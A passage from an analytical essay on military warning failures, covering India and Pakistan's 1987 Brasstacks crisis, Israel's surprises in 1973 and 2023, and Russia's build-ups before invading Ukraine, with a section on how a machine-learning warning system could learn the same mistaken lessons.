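American commanders in Europe did not respond to the Soviet alert of 1983, but three years later India and Pakistan repeatedly responded to each other's moves. The two countries had already fought three wars when India prepared a very large exercise called Brasstacks in the desert state of Rajasthan, next to Pakistan. Pakistan kept its armoured reserves in the field as a precaution. India took this as a threat and rushed troops to the border, and by late January 1987 several hundred thousand soldiers faced each other.

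### How big the exercise was

The idea dates from a 1986 briefing at which India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, asked whether the country had ever tested its capacity to mobilise for war, which it had not. *Krishnaswamy Sundarji* (Sharma, 2026), an article on a new biography of the general who then led the army, describes four phases. The army started with a map exercise in Delhi in May and June and held a computerised war game in November. It then worked out procedures for communications, electronic warfare and amphibious landings. Finally, in February and March 1987, troops and tanks were to fight a mock war in an area of about 160 by 240 kilometres parallel to the border.

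Published troop figures for Brasstacks differ by a factor of four. In February 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* put the expected number at about 150,000. Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (2001) gives an estimate of 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Brasstacks Crisis* (2022) gives a figure of more than half a million, in ten divisions and three brigades, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives about 600,000.

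In *Nuclear Crisis, Escalation Control, and Deterrence in South Asia*, Chari (2003), who co-wrote one of the standard histories of the crisis, also counts ten divisions, including both of India's strike corps, the formations it would use to invade. India's vice-chief of army staff told reporters at the time that five divisions came to 100,000 men. Ten would then come to about 200,000, close to Sagan's figure once some support troops are added. Half a million men would not fit into ten divisions, so the highest figures probably include support units and soldiers India later sent to the border, though none of these accounts explains its count.

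### What Pakistan could see

Pakistan knew an exercise was coming. India's director-general of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that troops would move to Rajasthan, and in November Gandhi assured Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammed Khan Junejo, that India did not mean to attack. But India gave no details, according to Chari. Chari thinks large exercises near this border need not cause a crisis when the other side gets some reassurance.

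The exercise looked alarming from Pakistan. It was held in northern Rajasthan, the most likely starting point for an Indian invasion, and its original plan ran east to west, towards Pakistan. The Indian army brought in large numbers of tanks by rail and issued live ammunition. Pakistani army headquarters concluded in one document that India had designed Brasstacks to cut Pakistan in two along a corridor 500 kilometres long. Pakistan's president, General Zia ul-Haq, feared that a quick Indian thrust would encourage separatists in two provinces. American military attachés in Delhi thought that if fighting broke out, Pakistan would last no more than a month unless India blundered or stopped.

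More sensors would have done little to calm Pakistan at this stage, because they would have shown more of the tanks and ammunition that were causing the alarm. A stolen copy of the exercise script might have made things worse, because the exercise was due to end with a simulated counter-offensive that included air strikes into Pakistan. Evidence about supplies was the exception. The Stimson Center's *Investigating Crises* notes that the theory of a planned war requires evidence that the troops had enough supplies and ammunition for a successful campaign. Satellites or agents could have looked for fuel and shells stockpiled behind the tanks, and small stocks would have been strong evidence against a planned invasion.

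Pakistan also had no firm date for the Indian troops to go home. India could have given one over the hotline that the two countries' military operations directorates had for such questions. But India withheld information that it thought Pakistan might use against it, and both sides stopped using the hotline after 8 December.

### How a precaution became evidence

Pakistan was holding its own winter exercises, with one armoured reserve in the south, around Bahawalpur, and another in the north, between the Ravi and Chenab rivers. The exercises ended by December. Indian intelligence then noticed that the southern reserve had stayed forward, ready for combat, instead of returning to its barracks.

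Indian commanders at first judged this correctly, or nearly so, thinking any adversary would naturally keep its forces in the field to watch an exercise of that size. Sharma reports the biographer's view that the reserve was there to defend against an Indian attack, a stronger motive than watching but still not an aggressive one.

Their calm ended when Pakistan moved troops closer to the border. From there the troops could threaten a bulge of Indian territory in Punjab, or the roads and railways linking Kashmir to the rest of India. Chari calls the manoeuvre dangerous. It made sense as a defence, since an army half the size of its rival's may do better to threaten something valuable than to wait for an attack. But Indian officers, seeing armour within reach of Punjab, could not know the reasoning behind it.

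India also lost track of a Pakistani armoured division. Grant Smith, who ran the India desk at the US State Department, recalls this in interviews published by ADST (2017), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. India believed the division was at a threatening point near the border and reacted accordingly, but it was further back, covering the routes by which India might invade. American officials, relying partly on satellites, told India that the division was not where it thought, without revealing where it was. Robert Oakley, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls doing the same for both governments whenever their intelligence services produced an alarming report. Smith says that participants at a later conference told the Americans this had helped. Both men are recalling their own successes, and Smith admits that Washington overestimated how well Delhi was managing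 the crisis. Still, better sensors helped here because India was missing a location, which a satellite can supply, and a position well behind the border fits defence better than attack.

India also treated Pakistan's moves as though India had done nothing to cause them, a mistake that knowing the location of Pakistan's forces would not have corrected. Suppose Pakistan would keep its reserve forward nine times in ten if it were planning an attack, and one time in twenty in a quiet winter if it were not. Seeing the reserve forward would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 and should raise an initial 2% estimate of attack to about 27%. But with Brasstacks across the border, Pakistan might keep its reserve forward eight times in ten even if it planned no attack. The likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.1, and the estimate would barely rise above 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show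 that India could have drawn the wrong conclusion from perfect intelligence about Pakistan's tanks. A warning program that tracks only the rival's forces would repeat the error, and if both sides used one, each side's precautions could raise the other's estimate of an attack.

India responded with an airlift and a large movement of troops by land into defensive positions along the border, and put its air force on alert. This was also a precaution, but Pakistan now faced an Indian army at the border as well as the one in the desert. By 23 January, in the words of India's foreign secretary, the situation had reached a "crescendo of tension".

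At this point Gandhi feared that Pakistan might start a war, according to the nuclear-policy scholar George Perkovich, whom Sagan quotes. Gandhi met a handful of officials and the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, to consider a pre-emptive attack on Pakistan's southern reserve. The attack would automatically have included Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Nobody asked the relevant agencies for analysis. Sundarji said that India could protect its cities from retaliation but, when pressed, could not say how. An adviser from the defence ministry argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed.

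The reserve that Pakistan had kept forward for protection nearly became the target of the attack it was meant to guard against. Pakistan could not have learned from any sensor that January whether India was going to attack, because Gandhi had not decided.

### The talks

Junejo telephoned Gandhi, and on 26 January Pakistan agreed to send a delegation to Delhi, which Chari treats as the peak of the crisis. Talks began on 31 January. On 4 February the two sides agreed to withdraw about 60,000 men each from the land between the Ravi and the Chenab within 15 days. They also promised to clear mines, close temporary airfields and lower the readiness of their navies.

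India refused to change its plans for the exercise, and Pakistan refused to pull back from its other positions while the exercise continued, so at least 100,000 men on each side stayed at the border. But each government had now heard the other's explanation. India accepted some of Pakistan's movements as precautionary, and its foreign secretary said the Pakistanis had left "considerably less concerned" about Brasstacks. The tanks remained in Rajasthan, but Pakistan was willing to tolerate them. Zia then came to India to watch a cricket match with Gandhi, a visit Oakley credits with stopping the manoeuvres.

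Some accounts say that nuclear weapons played a part in the crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Pakistani diplomats and scientists warned of a nuclear attack if India pressed forward. The best-known threat came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, in an interview with an Indian journalist. But Khan gave the interview on 28 January, two days after the crisis peaked, and it appeared in the press only on 1 March. He later denied its contents. Chari doubts that the interview made this a nuclear crisis.

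### Exercise, cover or bait

Historians still disagree about what Sundarji wanted. In the traditional account, which Sagan attributes to the political scientist Devin Hagerty among others, India held a normal exercise, Pakistan misread it, and the security dilemma caused the crisis to escalate. Sagan argues instead that Sundarji hoped to provoke a Pakistani military response that would give India an excuse to attack and destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme before it produced a usable arsenal.

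Sagan's evidence comes mainly from two books published in 2000. The journalist Raj Chengappa based his on interviews, including one with a senior military associate of Sundarji's. P. N. Hoon, who led India's Western Army during the crisis, wrote in his memoirs that "Brasstacks was no military exercise" and that Gandhi did not know of the plans for war. Sagan adds that the theory would explain why India gave incomplete notice and then failed to use the hotline.

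Chari, writing two years after Sagan, calls Chengappa's story sensational and says that other sources do not corroborate it. Hoon's memoir, which Chari cites on another point, does support the story, but only weakly, since it is a general's claim thirteen years later about his former chief's secret intentions. India's silence on the hotline is also weak evidence, since Pakistan stopped using it too. Even if Sundarji favoured a strike in January 1987, when Gandhi himself feared a Pakistani attack, he need not have designed the exercise months earlier to bring one about. Sundarji maintained that India had no intention of attacking and had prepared deep thrusts only in case Pakistan attacked first. His biographer calls Brasstacks a show of strength, but also describes a parallel plan, later shelved, to seize territory in Pakistani-held Kashmir and in Punjab.

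The evidence suggests that Sundarji was ready for a war and perhaps would have welcomed one, but it does not show that the Indian government planned one. Pakistan's analysts had to consider more than whether Brasstacks was an exercise or an attack. Moving Pakistan's reserves forward was the right response if Brasstacks was cover for an invasion, but it was what Sundarji wanted if the exercise was bait. A warning system that estimates only the probability of attack would not help with that decision, because the probability may depend on the response.

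### The 1991 agreement

The two countries came close to repeating the crisis in 1990, with the roles partly reversed. During an uprising in Kashmir, Pakistan left troops in their exercise areas after a large exercise of its own, and India quietly reinforced Kashmir and Punjab. Chari suggests that because India did this quietly, Pakistan imagined a much larger force. This time India invited American attachés to tour its bases, and they found its armoured strike forces in their peacetime locations. American attachés in Pakistan also found no preparations for war. The attachés' reports reassured both governments, neither of which would have believed the same assurances from the other.

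On 6 April 1991, India and Pakistan signed an agreement on advance notice of exercises, manoeuvres and troop movements. It covers exercises by a corps of two or more divisions near the international border, and by a single division near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, or between the Ravi and Chenab rivers. Each government must send the other written notice through diplomatic channels, with longer notice for larger exercises.

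| Exercise | Notice |
|---|---|
| Air exercises | 15 days |
| One division | 30 days |
| A corps | 60 days |
| Larger than a corps | 90 days |

The notice must give the exercise's area, planned duration and participating formations, and the main force may not exercise in the direction of the other country. For the final phase of Brasstacks, India would have had to send notice by early November 1986, a month before hotline contact stopped, and turn the exercise away from Pakistan. The rules would have done less about Pakistan's reserve, because a stated end date shows when troops stay on, but those that stayed on in December 1986 were there to defend.

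Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the two armies have kept to these rules, because the notices pass privately between governments. The hotline's record in 1986 is a reason for caution. Informal restraints have sometimes lasted longer. CLAWS's *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), a brief from an Indian army think tank, recounts that both sides avoided bombing cities and dams in the 1971 war without any formal arrangement. Chari attributes this to neither side being able to defend its own cities, and neither army gains anything so immediate from announcing an exercise.

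The 1991 agreement also does little when a government wants to look threatening. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India sent an estimated 800,000 troops to the border, partly to put pressure on Pakistan, so advance notice would not have cleared up any misunderstanding. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, Pakistan reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, which would include this one. The fighting of 7 to 10 May consisted largely of air, missile and drone strikes, which the agreement does not regulate, and the public record does not show whether exercise notices continued in those weeks. The hotline did work this time, and the two directors-general of military operations spoke on 10 May and agreed to stop firing.

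## Israel in 1973 and 2023: attacks taken for exercises

Israel has twice mistaken attack preparations for exercises, the opposite of the error India and Pakistan made when each took the other's precautions for preparations to attack. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory that Israel had captured six years earlier, after Egypt had assembled its army under cover of an exercise. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence and killed nearly 1,200 people. Israeli officers had taken some of the fighters' preparations for training. Both times, Israel already had the enemy's plan and had seen similar preparations end without a war.

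### The exercise at the Suez Canal

In late September 1973, Egypt announced an exercise along the canal for 1 to 7 October. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) describes large convoys arriving every night behind the sand ramparts on the Egyptian side, and tractors loud enough to keep the Israeli soldiers opposite awake. Egypt also called up reservists for four divisions, then announced publicly on 4 October that it had released 20,000 of them. Copple argues that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to stop Israel from calling up its own reserves two days before the attack, and did not need complete surprise.

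Most of the Egyptians who took part seem to have believed it was an exercise. Israel later interrogated 281 captured Egyptian officers, and The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that 18 of them knew of the attack by 4 October and seven more by 5 October. If an Israeli agent had spoken to any of the other 256 on 5 October, the officer would have sincerely described an exercise.

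Egypt had also massed troops at the canal in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence, defended his judgement by telling the official inquiry that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time does not take it "as data of war, but as data of a drill". Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, quotes this from minutes that Israel released forty years after the war. Zeira's reasoning was not foolish, since the three earlier build-ups had ended peacefully, but he had misunderstood one of them.

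### The false alarm that was not false

In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war in a costly redeployment called Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, saying the Arab states knew they were not ready. The Egyptian army stood down, and insiders praised Zeira for keeping his nerve. After that, neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged him.

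It emerged after the war that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had intended to attack in May but postponed because his Syrian ally, Hafez al-Assad, wanted a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. Elazar's alarm was therefore closer to the truth than Zeira's reassurance, but Israeli intelligence remembered May as a success. Yona Bendman, who ran the Egyptian desk, told the inquiry that the correct call in May made the analysts confident in the same judgement in October, and that most of them still held it on 5 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. The inquiry recommended Bendman's dismissal, so he had a reason to describe the mistake as widely shared, but his testimony about the influence of May agrees with Zeira's.

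American analysts reasoned similarly. They saw Egypt's activity in late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises and mobilisations, according to an internal memorandum circulated with Colby (1973), in *Post Mortem on Arab-Israeli Conflict*. Sadat had also declared 1971 the year of decision and then done nothing. A CIA historian writes in the agency's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) that Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in two years, and that reading the activity as an exercise was a reasonable interpretation of the facts.

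### The assumption about Egypt's aims

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the surprise mainly on what it called "the conception", military intelligence's belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to paralyse Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Brookings' *Enigma* traces this belief to Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president, who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Marwan reported that Sadat would not fight until he had long-range bombers, and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv. Israeli analysts went further and concluded that the Arab states would not start a war for years because they would lose it.

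Egypt then changed its plan. According to Copple, it decided that it would lose too many aircraft in strikes on Israeli airfields and planned to send ground forces across the canal instead. Zeira went on watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign. The conception was out of date, but it was harder to give up than a prejudice because it was specific and well sourced.

Someone who holds an assumption this firmly may still doubt that an attack is coming after seeing a lot of evidence for one. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 and then sees three independent signs, each 19 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. The chance rises to about 1 in 530 after one sign, 3.5% after two and 41% after three. An analyst who started at 1 in 200 would reach 97% after the same three signs. On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence was still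 reporting a "low" and "lower than low" probability of war.

The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) adds that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to their fear of Israel, and spread many false reports of that fear. Israeli intelligence had an explanation for most of what it saw in the last days before the attack.

| Date in 1973 | What Israel saw or heard | How intelligence chiefs handled it |
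|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan tells the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces are in position to attack and that Egypt will probably join them | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| Late September onwards | Convoys reach the canal every night | Part of the exercise that Egypt had announced |
| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov reports that the exercise may be a cover for war | Ignored |
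| 4 October | Egypt announces the release of reservists | Evidence that it was only exercising |
| By 5 October | Syria's forces at the front are larger than ever before | A defensive deployment |
| 5 October | More Egyptian infantry and ammunition move towards the canal | Confidence weakens, but the estimate stays "low probability" |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan warns that both countries will attack towards evening on 6 October | Zeira accepts that war is coming |

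Zeira passed on the last warning at about 4.30 a.m. and said the attack would come at 6 p.m. It came at about 2 p.m. Israel had about nine and a half hours to prepare, although its plans assumed at least two days' warning, and military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days was more likely.

### Evidence that an exercise could not explain

Everything seen at the canal fitted both an exercise and an attack, but some evidence from elsewhere was more useful for telling them apart. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that a foreign power friendly to Egypt had become worried about its citizens and their families there. Egypt's annual exercise would have given that power no reason to worry about them. The agency also noticed that Egyptian forces had changed how they protected their communications.

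*NSA Was Right* (Keeley 2023) describes how the NSA's warning went unheeded. The agency was sending about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts could read. Two days before the war, it took the unusual step of briefing the CIA in person. CIA analysts, who lacked the NSA's technical knowledge of Egyptian signals, treated whatever the NSA reported as further evidence of an exercise. Keeley relies heavily on the NSA's own histories, and nearly all of the original reports remain secret, so outsiders cannot check how clear they were.

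Hours before the attack, the CIA judged that the activity might be "on a somewhat larger scale and more realistic than previous exercises" but did not seem to be preparation for an offensive (quoted in WMRA, 2013). The analysts had correctly noticed the difference but fitted it to the explanation they already had. The memorandum on the post-mortem required investigators to find out how the build-up had differed from earlier exercises and why analysts had discounted the differences.

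Israel also had a way to get better evidence but did not use it until 14 hours before the attack. Colonel Menachem Digli, a senior intelligence officer, testified that he had asked Zeira two or three times a day, from Sunday to Thursday, to switch on special listening devices in Egypt. Zeira refused until midnight on Friday. Digli did not expect a war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to justify using everything Israel had.

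The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, and an extensive one on Friday morning even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, notes that Israeli leaders also feared that full mobilisation would escalate the crisis, which was a reasonable fear if the exercise was real. Dayan took a smaller precaution after King Hussein's warning, sending one more armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, facing Syria, though he thought war unlikely. That doubled the Israeli tanks there to 177, against 1,400 Syrian ones, and according to *Enigma* it saved the Israeli position there.

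### Hamas's plan and its exercises

Israel also had a copy of Hamas's plan before the 2023 attack. In 2018, Israeli intelligence learned of a plan to storm the border, and in the spring of 2022 it obtained a detailed version, known as Jericho Wall. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up Hamas's forces, not something that Hamas meant to carry out soon. They kept to this view although Hamas had held exercises that simulated capturing Israeli villages and bases. The exercises alone could not show whether Hamas meant to carry out the plan, because armies also train for plans they never use.

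The plan was also much bigger than the army had imagined. Southern Command, which guards the Gaza border, had prepared for, at worst, several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that the army counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence that day.

A non-commissioned officer known as V., in Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was one of the few people who took the plan seriously. According to The Jerusalem Post, she followed Hamas exercises in which fighters talked about killing everyone in certain villages and the invading force was far larger than in Israel's worst-case scenario. In 2022 she began to warn of an invasion. When none came, most of her colleagues decided she was being overdramatic. Her superior in the Gaza Division's intelligence staff treated the idea as fantasy. V. warned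 again in September 2023, though she never predicted a date.

During the war, captured documents and prisoners revealed that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence noticed nothing on the first two occasions. It warned of danger in April 2023, but when nothing happened the army classed the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources. Army intelligence officers now cite these episodes to argue that the whole country had failed to imagine an invasion, an argument that spreads the blame beyond their own service. Even so, the history matches that of May 1973, when an attacker also postponed an attack and the defender took the quiet that followed as proof that no attack had been coming.

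The army had also set up red teams to argue against the accepted view, as Jervis had recommended. They reported at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed with the accepted view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate.

### The night of 6–7 October

The first signs came at about 9 p.m. on 6 October 2023, nine and a half hours before the attack. Hamas operatives were entering tunnels and preparing rockets, and dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated in Gaza. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, which summarises the army's inquiry, reports that intelligence officers had a plausible explanation for each of the five, usually that similar things had happened in earlier weeks, months or years. They also thought Hamas might be taking precautions, because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested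 that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders.

Other signs reassured officers. The weekly riots at the border fence had stopped that Friday, and one duty officer told investigators he had nothing to write in his daily report. According to Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said*, commanders relied on signs that Hamas was only conducting an exercise.

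According to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), users in Gaza activated 45 SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. At 3.03 a.m. the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, told other security bodies that this, together with other signs, could point to an attack. But its officers had played down the activations because there had been a similar number in the same period a year earlier.

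That earlier period was October 2022, one of the three times Hamas reportedly came close to invading. The link between those cards and the postponed attack is an inference from the dates. If it is correct, the officers compared preparations for one attack with preparations for another and concluded that nothing was unusual.

Nobody raised even the lowest level of intelligence alert. Southern Command planned to fly more surveillance the next day, and the generals left the readiness of the 671 soldiers in the Gaza Division unchanged, partly because visible precautions might have shown Hamas what Israel could overhear. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its sources, and that someone would probably have raised an alert if any single authority had seen all the signs together.

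### Did the sensors make it worse?

Some of the blame has fallen on Israel's reliance on technology. Army intelligence told investigators that too many of its officers had trained in technology and too few understood Hamas, and that many analysts could examine tiny details but no longer saw long-term plans. The army had closed its own network of human sources in Gaza in 2012, and by 2023 Israel depended more on electronic spying. Hamas left a misleading trail on the channels that Israel monitored and passed its real orders by old-fashioned means.

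Technology also gave commanders false confidence. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the military trusted its intelligence and the border barrier to prevent a large ground invasion, although the barrier's designers had meant it for protests and small infiltrations. After 11 days of fighting in May 2021, in which Israel used artificial intelligence, its leaders believed they had shown Hamas how badly Israel could hurt it. The army thought it had destroyed 100 of the 500 kilometres of Hamas's tunnels, but it had destroyed only about 25.

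But the sensors did pick up signs of the attack. Electronic collection found the SIM cards and the rocket movements, and soldiers watching the border reported unusual activity the evening before. V., who came closest to the right answer, worked in an electronic intelligence unit. Human sources might not have helped either. In 1973 Israel had an exceptionally well-placed human source and was still surprised. The Jerusalem Post reports a dispute over whether, in 2023, the Shin Bet had lost most of its informants in Gaza or still had many who gave no warning.

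Unit 8200's worst gap also came from a human decision to follow senior Hamas leaders and not lower-ranking commanders, so the unit missed the hundreds of phones and radios that came into use that night. In the published accounts, officers made every decisive judgement themselves, and no software labelled the signs harmless. Reliance on technology probably narrowed what Israel collected and made its leaders feel safer, but it does not explain why they dismissed the evidence they had.

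### What a model would learn from the same record

A machine-learning system could make this error without any pride or groupthink. If Israeli analysts in September 1973 had trained a program to sort Egyptian build-ups into exercises and attacks, they would have labelled all three recent examples "exercise". With no recent attack to learn from, the program would probably have classified the fourth build-up as an exercise too.

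A longer record would make the program more confident that the next build-up was peaceful. A simple estimate from Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one to the number of past attacks and divides by the number of build-ups plus two. After three peaceful build-ups, it gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next one is an attack, and after 30 it gives 1 in 32. The formula assumes that attacks occur at a fixed rate, but Sadat could choose which build-up to turn into a war. A rival that wants to use an exercise as cover can keep holding exercises until the estimate is low, and then attack.

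The labels may also be wrong. If the analysts had known the truth about May 1973 and counted it as an attack, Laplace's estimate for October would have doubled to 2 in 5. They could not have known, because Sadat's reasons came out only after the war. Israel likewise learned of Hamas's postponed invasions only after Hamas attacked. Developers should therefore label many build-ups that ended quietly as "unknown" instead of recording them all as exercises.

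Tuning a system to avoid false alarms makes this worse. Suppose an Israeli warning system had sounded an alarm in April 2023, as human analysts did, and its developers had then raised its threshold until the April signs no longer triggered it. If the signs in October were no stronger, the system would not have sounded an alarm on the night of the attack. The developers would have thought they were fixing a fault, and their tests would have shown fewer false alarms.

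Software could have helped in 1973, when analysts treated the October build-up like earlier ones although it was larger. A program that compared the numbers of tanks, brigades and ammunition trains with those of 1971 and 1972 could have reported the difference every day, unaffected by the analysts' wish to protect the reputation they had gained in May. The same kind of comparison would have failed in 2023, because the number of SIM cards was about the same as the year before.

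Running several models and looking for disagreement may not help much either, because models trained on the same record are likely to share its mistakes. The red teams of September 2023 worked from the same intelligence as the analysts they were checking and reached nearly the same conclusion. V. reached a different conclusion because she paid attention to what Hamas was rehearsing, while her colleagues gave more weight to the fact that no invasion had followed. A warning model could use both kinds of evidence, since an exercise that ends peacefully shows only that no attack came that time, and its content still shows what the fighters are learning to do.

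## Russia's build-ups around Ukraine, 2021–22

In October 1973, Israeli analysts judged an Egyptian build-up by earlier ones that had ended peacefully. Analysts watching Russia faced a similar sequence within a single year. Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and sent most of them home, held a large exercise called Zapad with Belarus in September, began building up again in late October, and invaded on 24 February 2022. American and British intelligence had predicted the invasion, but French and German intelligence and Ukraine's president had doubted it, although they knew about the troops.

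### The same equipment in three places

In March and April 2021, Russia's 41st Combined Arms Army sent vehicles thousands of kilometres from central Russia to Pogonovo, a training ground south of Voronezh. On 22 April the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said they would stay in the west until after the Zapad exercise and then go home. The defence-intelligence company Janes (2021) reported that some of them left Pogonovo in July for the exercise. In October it found that others had probably moved to Yelnya, in the Smolensk region, instead of returning to Siberia. By December, Janes had identified some 700 tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and howitzers at Yelnya.

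The table compares the three episodes. A battalion tactical group is a Russian battalion with its own artillery and support, usually several hundred soldiers. The spring troop figures come from the Jamestown Foundation's *The Russian Military Buildup Around Ukraine*, and the medical entry comes from CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border*, which analysed satellite images of Pogonovo. Most of the information on Zapad comes from *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024). The winter entries draw on the same study, a Congressional Research Service report (2021) and its 2022 update, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service.

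| | Spring 2021 | Zapad, September 2021 | Winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 105,000 | Up to 200,000 according to Russia, a grossly inflated figure | About 75,000 in early December, 150,000 or more in February |
| Units | 53 battalion tactical groups | Russian and Belarusian forces | 83 groups by 5 February, 14 more on the way |
| Logistics | Supply site near Voronezh | Large ammunition stocks stayed in Belarus afterwards | Full logistic support, with ammunition moved towards Ukraine |
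| Medical supplies | Field hospital at Pogonovo | None reported | Field hospitals at several sites, and blood |
| Duration | February to late April, but equipment stayed | September, but some units stayed | Late October until the invasion |
| Official explanation | Surprise readiness check, in response to NATO | Planned joint exercise | Scheduled exercises, including one in Belarus |

For months, the troop counts were misleading. In early December, when Washington was already warning its allies of an invasion, Russia had fewer troops near Ukraine than in April. Janes' *Russian build-up on Ukrainian border enters new stage* estimated that there was equipment for 50 to 65 battalion tactical groups, about as many as in spring, but not enough soldiers to operate all of it. The counts aren't strictly comparable because analysts defined the area differently. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid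 in months of plans, warnings* (2022) gives 90,000 troops for early November, more than the official American estimate a month later. The winter force did not clearly exceed the spring one until around the start of February.

Field hospitals also failed to distinguish exercises from attack preparations. Satellites photographed one at Pogonovo ten months before the invasion, although Copple treats them as a sign from the last days before it. Meta-Defense's *The dazzling deployment of Russian force makes European security paradigms obsolete* (2022) argues that the spring force had no field hospitals and too little fuel and ammunition to be a convincing threat. It was wrong about the hospitals and may have been wrong about the supplies. In April 2021 the imagery blog T-Intelligence wrote that a new site near Voronezh looked like a logistics base that could support operations towards the Ukrainian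 border.

### What Washington and London knew

Zapad gave American analysts an early clue. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, the Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that the exercise was larger than the previous year's and had a different mix of forces. The agency's director called its size a "pretty significant tell", but he said so after the invasion, and a larger exercise can have innocent causes. British officials noticed that important units stayed in Belarus after Zapad with large stocks of ammunition, which was harder to explain as training.

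In the spring, analysts could see the troops in images but had little understanding of what Moscow intended, according to BBC's *Ukraine*. The US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, thought President Vladimir Putin might be considering a limited incursion. A Western official told the BBC that, from the summer, intelligence showed "a small group of senior people planning for a full military invasion". In mid-October, President Biden's advisers briefed him using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. They described a Russian plan to attack on several fronts in winter, capture Kyiv and remove Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

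By then the main alternative to an invasion was a bluff, in which Russia had massed troops only to frighten Ukraine and NATO. Everything that satellites could see fitted this well, because a bluff works only if the other side sees it. Secret preparations are harder to explain as a bluff. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour has little reason to confine the planning to a small group, or to recruit Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation, as Washington said Russia was doing. But as with Hamas's plan, having a copy of the plan did not settle whether the other side would carry it out.

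Russia also kept the plan from most of the people who would carry it out. American analysts were puzzled to find that field commanders had not received war plans and that arriving troops did not know they were probably about to fight. Like most Egyptian officers in 1973, these soldiers could have sincerely said they were on an exercise, whether they were questioned or overheard.

Reports of blood supplies also depended on secret sources. On 28 January, three unnamed American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood towards Ukraine (*Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say*, 2022). Ukraine's defence ministry answered that such reports might be part of Russia's psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, publicly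 confirmed the report in February. Blood spoils, so moving it is a wasteful way to bluff. Still, KION reported that one official had told CNN it was not an absolute indicator of an invasion.

The CIA reported in December and January that Putin had not yet decided to invade, and it did not become convinced that he had until February, according to The Intercept (2022). The officials who described these reports would not say what evidence they were based on, so outsiders cannot judge them. The CIA's director, William Burns, had left Moscow in November believing that Putin had already decided. Pentagon analysts argued that the deployment was much larger than a bluff would require, citing its scale and cost.

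If Putin did leave the decision until late, then for most of the winter there was not yet a true answer to whether Russia would invade, which is the difficulty Jervis described. American officials also gave dates that turned out to be wrong, including 20 January and 16 February. These errors did little harm because governments that believed the warning used the time to send weapons and prepare sanctions, and they did not need an exact date for either.

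### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv disagreed

French military intelligence followed the build-up closely from Zapad onwards. At a NATO briefing in November, French and German officials pointed out that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had assembled. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, later said that French analysts had concluded that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The analysts expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack, and changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion.

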